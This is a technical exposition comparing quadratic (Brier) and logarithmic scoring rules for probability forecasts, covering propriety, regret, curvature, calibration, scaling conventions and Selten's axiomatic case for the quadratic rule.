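# Quadratic versus logarithmic scoring of probability forecasts, and what each charges for confident errors

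## How a probability forecast is scored

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an uncertain event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. A scoring rule is a formula that grades the forecast by comparing that number with what happens. Two rules dominate in practice. The quadratic rule, or Brier score, grades a forecast by its squared distance from the outcome. The logarithmic rule grades it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) notes that the public forecasting sites Good Judgement Open and Metaculus use the quadratic and logarithmic rules, respectively.

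Under either rule, a forecaster scores best on average by stating the probability she believes. The rules penalize errors differently, and the difference is largest for confident errors, meaning forecasts near 0 or 1 that the outcome or the true odds contradict.

### The trouble with counting calls

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. The obvious way to grade her is to treat any figure above 50% as a prediction of rain, then count right and wrong predictions. She expects to be wrong 30% of the time whether she announces 51%, 70% or 100%. This method therefore gives her no reason to report 70% instead of a more confident figure that her audience might prefer.

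Partial credit, which scores a forecaster by the probability she placed on whatever happened, makes things worse because it rewards exaggeration. If she believes an event is 70% likely, she expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 by saying 70%, but 0.70 by saying 100%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows the same fault with a fair die. A player who knows that the chance of a six is about 17% averages 0.72 by saying so and 0.80 by saying 5%.

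Brier (1950) complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* of "hedging" and "playing the system" among meteorologists, who often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to analyse the weather.

### Loss, expected loss and propriety

Write y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. Let q be the probability the forecaster reports and p the probability she believes. A loss ℓ(y, q) is the penalty her forecast receives once the outcome is in, so lower is better. Before then she can only average over the two possibilities, which gives the expected loss:

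L(p, q) = p ℓ(1, q) + (1 − p) ℓ(0, q)

A scoring rule is proper if, for every p, no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one, q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) defines the terms this way, while *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) uses "proper" to mean strictly proper.

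Brehmer and Gneiting point out that the count of wrong calls, which they judge the most popular performance measure for yes-or-no classification, is proper but not strictly proper. Partly for this reason, *SLEP025*, a pending proposal for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, would stop using accuracy as the default score. Partial credit, turned into the absolute loss |y − q|, is not proper. Its expected value is p + (1 − 2p)q, a straight line in q, so it is lowest at q = 1 if p is above one half and at q = 0 if p is below.

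The two rules that matter here have these losses:

- Quadratic loss: (y − q)², which is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not.
- Logarithmic loss: −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not.

To see that the quadratic rule is strictly proper, write out the expected loss, p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², and differentiate with respect to the report:

dL/dq = −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 2(q − p)

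The derivative is negative while q is below p and positive once q is above it, so the expected loss falls until q reaches p and rises afterwards. For the logarithmic rule the expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and

dL/dq = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q))

The denominator is positive for any q strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign again depends only on q − p and the minimum again falls at q = p. (When p is exactly 0 or 1, the best report is that same endpoint, with a loss of zero.)

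For the forecaster who believes 70%, the expected losses under the four schemes come out as follows.

| Scheme | Reports 60% | Reports 70% | Reports 90% | Reports 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calls | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Absolute loss | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Quadratic loss | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Logarithmic loss | 0.632 | 0.611 | 0.765 | infinite |

Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, generalize the differentiation into a test. At the honest report, q = p, the slope of ℓ(0, q) divided by the slope of ℓ(1, q) must equal −p/(1 − p). Both rules pass, since the two slopes are 2q and −2(1 − q) for the quadratic rule and 1/(1 − q) and −1/q for the logarithmic rule. Propriety fixes only the ratio of the slopes, not their size, so there are infinitely many proper rules.

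The letter p can mean two things. Jolliffe and Stephenson treat it as the forecaster's belief, and they warn against calling it the "true probability" because two forecasters may hold different values for the same event. Alternatively, p can be the real long-run frequency and q a sincere but mistaken opinion. The algebra is the same in both cases. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) cover them in separate exercises. The exercise on honesty shows that a forecaster who misreports her belief expects a higher loss. The exercise on accuracy shows that when two forecasters face the same sequence of events, the one with the right probability ends up with the lower loss.

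### The generating function and its tangents

Even an honest forecaster expects some loss, because she does not know whether it will rain. Under the quadratic rule her lowest expected loss is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at 70%. Under the logarithmic rule it is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the Shannon entropy of information theory, which is 0.611. The generating function G is minus this lowest expected loss:

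- Quadratic: G(p) = p² − p
- Logarithmic: G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Both functions are zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and negative in between, with their minimum at p = 1/2, where the forecaster is most uncertain.

The curve of honest losses determines the whole scoring rule, including the losses for dishonest reports. If the report q is fixed and p varies, the expected loss is a straight line in p, because p only weights two fixed losses, one for each outcome. Plotting minus the expected loss for every possible report therefore gives a family of straight lines, one for each q. At each p the honest report has the highest line, so G is the upper edge of the family. An upper edge of straight lines can only bend upwards, so G is convex. The line for report q meets G at p = q and lies below it everywhere else, so it is the tangent to G at q.

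The recipe for recovering the losses follows. Draw the tangent to G at the reported probability. Its height at the right-hand end, p = 1, is minus the loss if the event happens, and its height at the left-hand end, p = 0, is minus the loss if it does not. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the formulas, which in terms of losses are:

ℓ(1, q) = −G(q) − (1 − q) G′(q)

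ℓ(0, q) = −G(q) + q G′(q)

Under the quadratic rule, a report of 90% gives G a value of −0.09 and a slope, 2q − 1, of 0.8. Moving right by 0.1 along the tangent raises the height to −0.01, and moving left by 0.9 lowers it to −0.81. The losses are therefore 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry, the same values that (y − q)² gives. The slope is the difference between the two losses, 0.81 − 0.01, and so measures how much the forecaster's loss depends on whether it rains.

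Conversely, any smooth, strictly convex curve on the interval from 0 to 1 gives a strictly proper rule when the losses are read off its tangents. Neyman credits this theorem to the mathematician Leonard Savage, who published it in 1971.

### Regret

The same graph shows how much a misreport adds to the expected loss. Suppose the forecaster who believes the probability is 70% announces 90%. At p = 0.7, the tangent drawn at 0.9 has height −0.25, so her expected loss is 0.25. The curve has height −0.21 there, so her expected loss from reporting 70% would be 0.21. The misreport therefore adds 0.04.

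This gap is the regret: the extra expected loss from reporting q when the probability is p, or L(p, q) − L(p, p). For the quadratic rule it simplifies to

(p − q)²

and for the logarithmic rule to

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one distribution lies from another. In the example the quadratic regret is (0.7 − 0.9)² = 0.04 and the KL divergence is 0.154. Order matters for the second figure. If the forecaster believed 90% and reported 70%, the quadratic regret would still be 0.04, but the KL divergence would be 0.116.

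Neyman interprets regret in three ways. It can be what a forecaster loses by lying, what she loses by being sincerely mistaken, or the value of new evidence that moves someone from q to p.

### Curvature

Curvature is the second derivative of the generating function, G″(p), which measures how quickly the curve bends away from its tangents. For the quadratic rule it is 2 at every probability. For the logarithmic rule it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which equals 4 at 50% and about 11.1 at 90%. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, tabulates both curvatures, calling curvature the "penalty" and slope the "exposure".

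In the earlier proofs of propriety, the derivative of the expected loss was q − p multiplied by the curvature at the reported probability q. This curvature is 2 for the quadratic score and 1/(q(1 − q)) for the logarithmic score. Integrating the derivative from p to q gives the regret.

### Calibration

The true probability p can't be observed for a single rainy day, so regret is measured over a record of forecasts, with observed frequencies in place of p. Forecasts are calibrated when events given a probability q happen with frequency q, so that rain falls on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Calibration can be checked by grouping the forecasts by their stated probability q and finding the frequency f of the event in each group. The average loss of a group is L(f, q), which is the sum of −G(f), the average loss if the forecasts had been f, and the regret of reporting q instead. Under any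 strictly proper rule, the regret is zero only if the group is calibrated.

In Brier's series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained on only half the occasions when the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more. If we take 90% as typical of that group, the regret is 0.16 under the quadratic rule and 0.51 under the logarithmic rule.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast informative. Brier also printed ten forecasts of rain, which fell on three of the ten occasions. A forecast of 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, with an average quadratic loss of 0.21. The actual forecasts separated the wet occasions from the dry ones fairly well and had an average loss of 0.095. A proper rule rewards that sorting as well as calibration.

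### Signs and scales

Scores throughout this report are losses, so lower is better. Logarithms are natural, so logarithmic loss is measured in nats. The Brier score is the single-probability version, (y − q)², which ranges from 0 to 1.

Published figures often follow other conventions. Brier summed the squared errors over both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles every score and gives a range from 0 to 2. (The figures of 0.21 and 0.095 are half those he printed.) Current software offers both versions. By default, scikit-learn's *brier_score_loss* halves the sum for yes-or-no events and keeps the 0 to 2 range for events with more outcomes. Its documentation scores the same four forecasts at 0.0375 with halving and 0.075 without. Gneiting and Raftery use rewards and the doubled rule, so their G for the Brier score is −2p(1 − p), with a curvature of 4. Using logarithms to base 2 divides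 every logarithmic loss by ln 2, about 0.693, and gives the loss in bits. Metaculus publishes a Baseline score equal to 100(1 + log₂ q) for a yes-or-no event that happens, so a forecast of 50% scores zero and a forecast of certainty scores 100. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) uses a quadratic reward equal to 1 minus Brier's doubled loss.

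A single 70% forecast, on a day when it does rain, can therefore appear in print as any of these:

| Convention | Score |
|---|---|
| Quadratic loss, single probability | 0.09 |
| Quadratic loss, summed over both outcomes | 0.18 |
| Quadratic reward in Neyman and Roughgarden | 0.82 |
| Logarithmic loss in nats | 0.357 |
| Logarithmic loss in bits | 0.515 |
| Metaculus Baseline score | about +48 |

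None of this affects whether a rule is proper. Waghmare and Ziegel treat two rules as equivalent when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a term that depends only on the outcome, since the forecaster cannot influence that term. Adding such a term adds a straight line to G, which leaves its curvature unchanged, while multiplying the rule by a positive constant multiplies the curvature by that constant at every probability.

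Because either rule can be rescaled freely, a regret of 0.154 under the logarithmic rule and 0.04 under the quadratic rule does not show that the logarithmic rule is nearly four times as harsh. Neyman and Roughgarden put the two rules on a common scale by matching the range of their generating functions, which for their doubled quadratic rule means dividing the logarithmic rule by 2 ln 2. For the single-probability Brier score, the divisor is 4 ln 2, or about 2.77, which reduces the logarithmic regret from 0.154 to 0.055.

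## How curvature sets the cost of an error

Rescaling a rule multiplies its curvature by the same factor at every probability, so it cannot turn the quadratic rule's constant curvature of 2 into the logarithmic rule's 1/(p(1 − p)). Even after rescaling, the two rules differ in how the penalty for an error of a given size varies with the probability.

### Regret as a running total

Under both rules, the slope of the expected loss is the error in the report multiplied by the curvature there. The tangent formulas extend this to any smooth proper rule. If the probability is p, the expected loss at a report of t is

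L(p, t) = −G(t) − (p − t) G′(t)

Differentiating with respect to t produces one −G′(t) and one +G′(t), which cancel and leave

dL/dt = (t − p) G″(t)

Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, give the slope in this form, which is also the signal that a model follows in training. Adding up the slope as the report moves from p to q gives the regret:

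R(p, q) = ∫ (t − p) G″(t) dt, from t = p to t = q

Each small step dt from p towards q adds (t − p) × (curvature at t) × dt to the penalty. The first steps add almost nothing because t − p is close to zero. Later steps add more because t − p is larger, and more still if the curvature also rises. The formula also works when q is below p, since t − p and dt are then both negative.

*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) derives the same integral by adding up the losses from yes-or-no decisions, each weighted by the curvature at its threshold.

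With G″ = 2, the integral of 2(t − p) is (q − p)², the quadratic regret. With G″ = 1/(t(1 − t)), the integrand splits into two simple fractions,

(t − p)/(t(1 − t)) = (1 − p)/(1 − t) − p/t

and integrating them from p to q gives the KL divergence.

If q is close to p, the curvature hardly changes between them. It can then come outside the integral, which leaves

R(p, q) ≈ ½ G″(p) (q − p)²

MacKay derives this approximation from a Taylor series. The expected loss has zero slope at the honest report, so the first-order term vanishes and the squared term is the leading one. Under any smooth proper rule, a small error therefore adds little expected loss, and halving the error cuts the added loss to about a quarter.

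The regret is exactly half the squared gap between the truth p and the report q, times the curvature at some probability r between them: R(p, q) = ½ G″(r) (q − p)². This follows from the mean value theorem for integrals, because t − p never changes sign between p and q.

### The two curvatures side by side

Comparing the rules requires a choice of scale. Painsky and Wornell describe a common choice, which is to scale each rule so that its curvature is 2 at a forecast of 50%. This leaves the quadratic rule unchanged and halves the logarithmic rule, whose curvature there is 4.

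| True probability | Quadratic curvature | Logarithmic curvature, halved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 50.5 | 25 |
| 0.999 | 2 | 500.5 | 250 |
| 0.9999 | 2 | 5,000.5 | 2,500 |

Both curvatures are symmetric around one half, so the figures at 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 match those at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95. Between 30% and 70%, the two rules penalize small errors almost identically. As p approaches 1, the logarithmic curvature is roughly 1/(1 − p), so each extra nine in the forecast, such as going from 0.99 to 0.999, multiplies it by about ten.

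The ratio of the logarithmic penalty to the quadratic penalty for a small error depends on how the two rules are scaled. Neyman and Roughgarden match the ranges of the generating functions, which gives a ratio of 0.72 at 50% and 18 at 99%. On that scale, the logarithmic rule penalizes small errors less than the quadratic rule does for probabilities between about 24% and 76%. The ratio still grows by a factor of about 25 from 50% to 99%, because the logarithmic rule penalizes a tiny error about 25 times as much at 99% as at 50%, while the quadratic rule penalizes both equally.

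The logarithmic score's curvature, 1/(p(1 − p)), is also the Fisher information of a single yes-or-no observation, as Painsky and Wornell point out. Fisher information measures how much one observation reveals about p, so the score penalizes a small error more heavily where fewer observations are needed to detect it. An observed frequency over n trials has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Reducing that to 0.009 takes about 3,090 trials if the true probability is 50%, but only about 120 if it is 1%.

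The same growth is a drawback in statistical estimation. Dawid and Musio list bounded curvature among the conditions that, for a common type of model, keep one stray observation from moving an estimate arbitrarily far. The quadratic rule meets this condition, but the logarithmic rule does not.

### The same gap at 50% and at 1%

Suppose two forecasts are each 0.9 percentage points too low. One is 49.1% for an event with a true probability of 50%, and the other is 0.1% for an event with a true probability of 1%.

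| True probability | Report | Quadratic regret | Logarithmic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.491 | 0.000081 | 0.00016 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |

The quadratic rule charges them equally. The logarithmic rule charges the second forecaster 87 times as much as the first.

An insurer that sells $1,000 policies and sets premiums at the reported probability could reasonably judge an error by either the gap or the ratio between the reported and true probabilities. If the true probability is 0.5 and the report is 0.491, the insurer collects $491 per policy against an expected payout of $500. If the true probability is 0.01 and the report is 0.001, it collects $1 against $10. The shortfall is $9 in both cases, but it is a much larger share of the expected payout in the second. Quadratic regret depends only on the gap, while logarithmic regret depends mainly on the ratio when both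 probabilities are small. In that range, if the report is too low by a factor of k, logarithmic regret is close to p(ln k − 1 + 1/k), where p is the true probability. For p = 0.01 and k = 10, this gives 0.0140.

The factor of 87 is well above the 25 expected from the curvatures at 1% and 50%. The approximation ½ G″(p)(q − p)² gives a regret of only 0.0041 for the second forecaster, less than a third of the true figure, because the curvature rises from 101 at 1% to 1,001 at 0.1%. Sason (2026) warns in *Relative Entropy under Ordered Chi-Squared Constraints* that the approximation, though reliable when one probability approaches another that stays fixed, can fail when the probabilities themselves approach zero. In practice, the gap between p and q must be small compared with the distance from p to the nearer endpoint, and here it is nine-tenths of that distance.

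### Overconfidence without limit

Now let the true probability be 95%, and let the forecaster overstate it by more and more.

| Report | Quadratic regret | Logarithmic regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0016 | 0.041 |
| 0.999 | 0.0024 | 0.148 |
| 0.9999 | 0.00249 | 0.262 |
| 0.99999 | 0.00250 | 0.377 |
| 1 | 0.0025 | infinite |

The quadratic regret from overstating a 95% probability is at most (1 − 0.95)², or 0.0025, because the reported probability can't exceed 1. A forecaster who reports 99% incurs nearly two-thirds of that maximum. Reporting 100% instead would add only another 0.0009 to her regret on average.

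Logarithmic regret has no such ceiling, because the curvature grows fast enough to offset the shrinking gap between the report and 1. Once the report is extreme, each further nine, such as moving from 0.999 to 0.9999, adds about 0.115 to the regret, which is the 5% chance of failure multiplied by ln 10.

Logarithmic regret has no upper limit, but it rises slowly as the report approaches certainty. At a report of 99.9%, it is about 31 times the quadratic regret, with the curvatures matched at 50%. To bring it up to 1 nat, the forecaster would have to report a probability within about 4 in 100 billion of certainty. It becomes infinite only at a report of exactly 100%, or of 0% for an event that can happen.

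### Too high or too low

The overconfident forecasters so far erred towards 0% or 100%. To compare errors in both directions, suppose the true probability is 90% and one forecaster reports 95% while another reports 85%. The quadratic regret is 0.0025 for both. The logarithmic regret is 0.021 for the report of 95% and 0.011 for the report of 85%, so overstating the probability by five points produces nearly twice as much regret as understating it by five.

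The next term of the Taylor series accounts for most of the difference. Writing h for q − p, *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* gives the expansion

R(p, p + h) = ½ G″(p) h² + ⅓ G‴(p) h³ + …

The leading term matches an earlier result of Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*. It is the same for errors in either direction, because h² is. The cubic term changes sign with h, and its size depends on the third derivative, the rate at which the curvature itself is changing. For the quadratic rule that rate is zero. For the logarithmic rule it is

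G‴(p) = (2p − 1)/(p²(1 − p)²)

which is positive above one half and negative below it. At 90% it is about 98.8. The squared term then comes to 0.0139 for both forecasters, and the cubic term adds 0.0041 for the report of 95% and subtracts 0.0041 for the report of 85%. Smaller terms supply the rest. At exactly 50% the third derivative is zero, and the logarithmic rule charges equally for errors in either direction.

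*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) proves that the pattern is general. When two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the logarithmic rule gives a better expected score to the one with higher entropy, which is the one closer to 50%. The two tie only if the true probability is exactly 50%. The Brier score always gives both forecasts the same expected score.

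The asymmetry is strong enough to reverse rankings. Machete shows that a forecast on the overconfident side can lie closer to the truth and still lose under the logarithmic rule. With a true probability of 90%, compare a report of 94% with one of 85%:

| Report | Error | Quadratic regret | Logarithmic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 4 points too high | 0.0016 | 0.0119 |
| 0.85 | 5 points too low | 0.0025 | 0.0109 |

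The quadratic rule ranks the first report ahead of the second, and the logarithmic rule does the reverse. The logarithmic ranking switches when the first report reaches about 93.85%. Any report between 90% and that threshold beats 85% under both rules. The logarithmic rule does not simply reward vagueness, because when two forecasts err on the same side of the truth, both rules rank the closer one higher, so 85% beats 60%.

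The spherical rule, a third proper rule, provides a check on this explanation. It divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²), and MacKay's table shows that its curvature is greatest at 50% and falls towards the ends. If changing curvature causes the asymmetry, the asymmetry should be reversed under the spherical rule. Machete finds that the more confident of two equal and opposite errors does score better under this rule.

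Machete concludes that choosing a rule for comparing experts means choosing which departures from the truth one prefers. Machete recommends the logarithmic rule for seasonal forecasts of drought in Britain, where an understated risk could leave water companies unprepared, and the spherical rule for forecasts of extreme inflation, where an overstated risk could set off panic buying.

Because all three rules are proper, an honest forecaster has no reason to move her report towards 50%, even if she is unsure of the probability itself. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be 85% or 95%. Her best report is 90%, even under the logarithmic rule with its heavier penalty for overconfidence. *Divergence and Sufficiency for Convex Optimization* (Harremoës, 2017) shows that, for regrets of this kind, the report with the lowest average regret is always the average of the possible probabilities.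 The asymmetry matters afterwards, when someone compares forecasters who were sincere and wrong.

### What a single failure costs

Regret is an average over both outcomes, and the loss on a forecast that has just failed is usually far larger. For a confident forecast the realised losses are:

| Report | Quadratic loss if the event fails to happen | Quadratic loss if it happens | Logarithmic loss if it fails to happen | Logarithmic loss if it happens |
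|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.303 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 4.605 | 0.0101 |
| 0.999 | 0.998001 | 0.000001 | 6.908 | 0.0010 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99980001 | 0.00000001 | 9.210 | 0.0001 |

Under the quadratic rule, a failed forecast of 90% receives a penalty of 0.81 out of a maximum of 1, and the penalties for failures at 99% and 99.99% differ by only 0.02. Under the logarithmic rule, each extra nine adds 2.303 to the penalty, so the penalty for a failure at 99.99% is exactly four times the penalty at 90%.

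A large realised loss does not show that a forecast was bad. If the true probability of an event is 99.9%, the event fails to happen one time in a thousand. A forecaster who reported 99.9% then has a logarithmic loss of 6.908 nats but zero regret.

MacKay separates the parts for the quadratic score, and the same split works for any smooth proper rule. In terms of losses it is

ℓ(y, q) = −G(p) + R(p, q) − (y − p) G′(q)

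The first part is the average loss of someone who knows the true probability. The second is the regret. The third is luck, which averages to zero over the two outcomes and grows with the slope of the generating function at the reported probability.

If the event does not happen, the forecaster who reported 99.9% when the true probability was 95% has a logarithmic loss of 6.908. Of this, 0.199 is the expected loss of a correct forecast, 0.148 is regret from her error, and 6.561 is bad luck. Her quadratic loss of 0.998 divides into 0.0475, 0.0024 and 0.9481, in the same order. Under both rules, her error accounts for a tiny part of this loss, and its effect becomes clear only over many forecasts, as the luck cancels out.

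Realised losses can also make the two rules' incentives look more different than they are. Suppose a forecaster is deciding whether to move from 99% to 99.9%. Under the quadratic rule, the move lowers her loss by 0.000099 if the event happens and raises it by 0.0179 if it does not, a ratio of about 1 to 181. Under the logarithmic rule, the two amounts are 0.00905 and 2.303, a ratio of about 1 to 254. The move therefore lowers her expected loss if she believes the probability is above 99.45% under the quadratic rule, or above 99.61% under the logarithmic one. Curvature makes the changes in loss roughly a hundred times larger under the logarithmic rule, but the break-even points are close together because all proper rules share the same ratio of slopes at any given forecast.

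### Bounds between the two regrets

A forecaster with small regret under one rule may not have small regret under the other. How tightly regret under one rule limits regret under the other depends on the rules' curvature.

The lower bound takes one line. The product t(1 − t) is never more than ¼, so the logarithmic curvature is never less than 4. Putting 4 in place of the curvature in the regret integral can only reduce the total, and therefore

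KL ≥ 2(p − q)²

This is Pinsker's inequality for a yes-or-no event. In *On Relations Between the Relative Entropy and χ²-Divergence, Generalizations and Applications*, Nishiyama and Sason (2020) also use an integral to prove the version for any number of outcomes. The constant 2 is the best possible because the curvature at 50% is 4. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) generalizes the argument by showing that the regret of a well-behaved proper rule is at least (λ/2)(p − q)² for every p and q if and only if its curvature never falls below λ. Painsky and Wornell prove a similar bound between KL divergence and a family of other regrets, which underlies the claim that logarithmic loss is universal.

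An upper bound follows from the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1. Apply it to both logarithms in the KL divergence:

KL ≤ p(p/q − 1) + (1 − p)((1 − p)/(1 − q) − 1) = (p − q)²/(q(1 − q))

The right-hand side is the chi-squared divergence, familiar from tests of whether data fit a hypothesis. It equals the quadratic regret multiplied by the logarithmic curvature at the report. For small errors it is about twice the KL divergence, because it lacks the factor of ½ in the KL divergence's small-error approximation.

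Nishiyama and Sason have an upper bound without that defect, and for yes-or-no events it too has a short proof from curvature. The logarithmic curvature is itself a convex function, so between p and q it lies below the straight line joining its values at the two ends. Using that line in the regret integral gives

KL ≤ (p − q)² × [1/(6p(1 − p)) + 1/(3q(1 − q))]

The bound gives the curvature at the report q twice the weight of the curvature at the truth p, because the steps near q are farthest from p. It is tighter than the chi-squared bound when the curvature at the truth is less than four times the curvature at the report.

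| Truth → report | Lower bound | Logarithmic regret | Nishiyama and Sason's upper bound | Chi-squared upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 → 0.491 | 0.000162 | 0.000162 | 0.000162 | 0.000324 |
| 0.9 → 0.85 | 0.0050 | 0.0109 | 0.0112 | 0.0196 |
| 0.9 → 0.95 | 0.0050 | 0.0207 | 0.0222 | 0.0526 |
| 0.01 → 0.001 | 0.00016 | 0.0141 | 0.0284 | 0.0811 |
| 0.95 → 0.999 | 0.0048 | 0.148 | 0.810 | 2.40 |

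Near 50% the lower bound is almost exact, and the logarithmic regret is simply twice the quadratic. Towards the ends the bounds spread apart.

Because the lower bound holds everywhere, a small logarithmic regret guarantees a small quadratic one. If a forecaster's logarithmic regret averages 0.005 nats, her quadratic regret averages at most 0.0025, so her reports typically miss the true probability by no more than five percentage points.

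The upper bound on logarithmic regret, as a multiple of quadratic regret, rises as reports become more extreme. If every report lies between 10% and 90%, the logarithmic regret is at most about 11 times the quadratic regret. The multiplier is 101 for reports between 1% and 99%, and 1,001 for reports between 0.1% and 99.9%. If reports are unrestricted, no finite multiplier works. *On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2015) gives an upper bound for any finite number of outcomes, which also grows without limit as the smallest reported probability, in its denominator, approaches zero.

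Sason gives a sequence of examples in which the true probability is t, the report is t × e^(−1/t), and t shrinks towards zero. The gap between truth and report vanishes, and so does the quadratic regret, but the logarithmic regret approaches 1 nat. At t = 1%, the report is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶, the quadratic regret is 0.0001, and the logarithmic regret is 0.99 nats.

However, logarithmic regret can be small even when the report is extreme. In another of Sason's examples, the true probability is t and the report is t³. At t = 1%, the report is one in a million, ten thousand times too low, and the chi-squared bound is about 100. The regret is only 0.082, because the large penalty applies only when the event happens, which is 1% of the time. As t approaches zero, the bound goes to infinity and the regret goes to zero.

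## The case for the quadratic rule

Brier proposed the quadratic rule to stop weather forecasters from gaming their scores. In his 1950 paper, he warned that forecasters who put down only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, deceive only themselves. The rule still allows those forecasts but limits the penalty when they are wrong. A forecaster who says 0% and then sees rain loses 1 point, or 2 in Brier's doubled version, and the rest of her record still counts. A research section of the US Weather Bureau tried the score on six-hour rain forecasts. The Bureau's successor, the National Weather Service, later adopted a slightly modified version, according to *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988).

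Both rules are strictly proper, so resistance to gaming is not a reason to prefer the quadratic rule to the logarithmic one. The economist Reinhard Selten gave a further argument for the quadratic rule in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998). He wanted to compare theories that assign probabilities to what subjects will do in experiments.

### Selten's four axioms

Selten asked a scoring rule to meet four conditions:

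- **Symmetry.** Renumbering the possible outcomes leaves the score unchanged.
- **Elongational invariance.** Adding an extra outcome to the list, with a forecast probability of zero, leaves the scores for the other outcomes unchanged.
- **Incentive compatibility.** The rule is strictly proper.
- **Neutrality.** The regret from predicting p when q is true equals the regret from predicting q when p is true.

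He proved that only the quadratic rule, or a rescaled or shifted version of it, meets all four conditions. McCutcheon (2019) points out in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* that the logarithmic rule meets the first three, so the dispute is over the fourth, neutrality.

Selten defended neutrality with a thought experiment in which one of two theories is right and nobody knows which. The wrong theory's regret measures how far it is from the truth, and he argued that fairness requires this distance to be the same whichever theory is wrong. If one theory predicts that 1% of players will choose a certain move in a game and the other predicts 50%, the wrong theory's quadratic regret is 0.24 in either case. The logarithmic regret is 1.61 nats if the 1% theory is wrong and 0.64 nats if the 50% theory is wrong.

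Leonard Savage had found the two-outcome version in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery report his result that a symmetric regret for a yes-or-no event must be a linear function of (p − q)². Joyce (2009), in *Accuracy and Coherence*, describes a second way Savage derived the quadratic rule, by grading a forecast against probabilities instead of outcomes. If the grade depends only on the absolute differences between the forecast and those probabilities, and the rule is strictly proper, convex and additive across propositions, the rule must be quadratic.

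*The only symmetric inaccuracy measure is the Brier score* (2020) adapts Selten's proof and shows how little besides neutrality it needs. For a yes-or-no event the argument takes a few lines. Let a correct forecast of certainty cost 0 and a wrong one cost 1, and write H(q) for the expected loss of an honest forecast of q. Now compare q with a forecast of 100%. If the truth is 100% and the report is q, the regret is ℓ(1, q). If the truth is q and the report is 100%, the regret is (1 − q) − H(q). Neutrality makes the two equal, and the same comparison with 0% gives a second equation:

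ℓ(1, q) = (1 − q) − H(q)

ℓ(0, q) = q − H(q)

If we multiply the first equation by q and the second by 1 − q and add them, the left side becomes H(q). This gives H(q) = 2q(1 − q) − H(q), so H(q) = q(1 − q). Putting this back into the two equations gives losses of (1 − q)² and q².

The proof derives propriety rather than assuming it. It does assume a finite penalty for a forecast that is certain and wrong, which excludes the logarithmic rule from the start. For smooth proper rules, an argument from curvature reaches the same conclusion without that assumption. By the Taylor series for regret, exchanging the truth p and the report p + h changes the regret by about G‴(p)h³/6. Neutrality therefore requires G‴ to be zero everywhere, so the curvature must be constant.

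With more than two outcomes, the quadratic regret is the squared straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities. Joyce compares this to a round archery target, on which a miss of a given length loses the same number of points in every direction. Gneiting and Raftery report that Friedman (1983) called a rule effective for a given distance if a better expected score always goes with a smaller distance from the truth. The quadratic rule is effective for straight-line distance, but the logarithmic rule isn't, because when the truth is 90%, a report of 85% has a better expected score than one of 94%, even though 94% is closer.

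### Does neutrality assume what is in dispute?

Neutrality and constant curvature are the same condition for smooth proper rules, so anyone who thinks a one-point error matters more near 1% than near 50% rejects the neutrality axiom. McCutcheon accepts the other three axioms and therefore treats neutrality and the quadratic rule as equivalent.

A defender can answer that the premises of every valid characterization already contain its conclusion, and that the axiom should be judged by whether it is persuasive on its own. Neutrality requires a rule to treat two theories equally before anyone knows which is right, and it makes no reference to squares or curvature. Joyce finds Selten's argument for it correct, at least where the informativeness of the propositions is not at issue.

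The weaker part of Selten's argument is his claim that unequal treatment would have no justification. The speed at which evidence builds up might justify it. In the example of the game, each observation counts on average about two and a half times as heavily against a wrong prediction of 1% as against a wrong prediction of 50%. Selten's defender has to say that this measures how easily an error is detected, not how large it is. Savage did not base the choice of rule on symmetry. In a line that Machete quotes, he wrote that the criteria must come from the ways in which actual subjects depart from the ideal.

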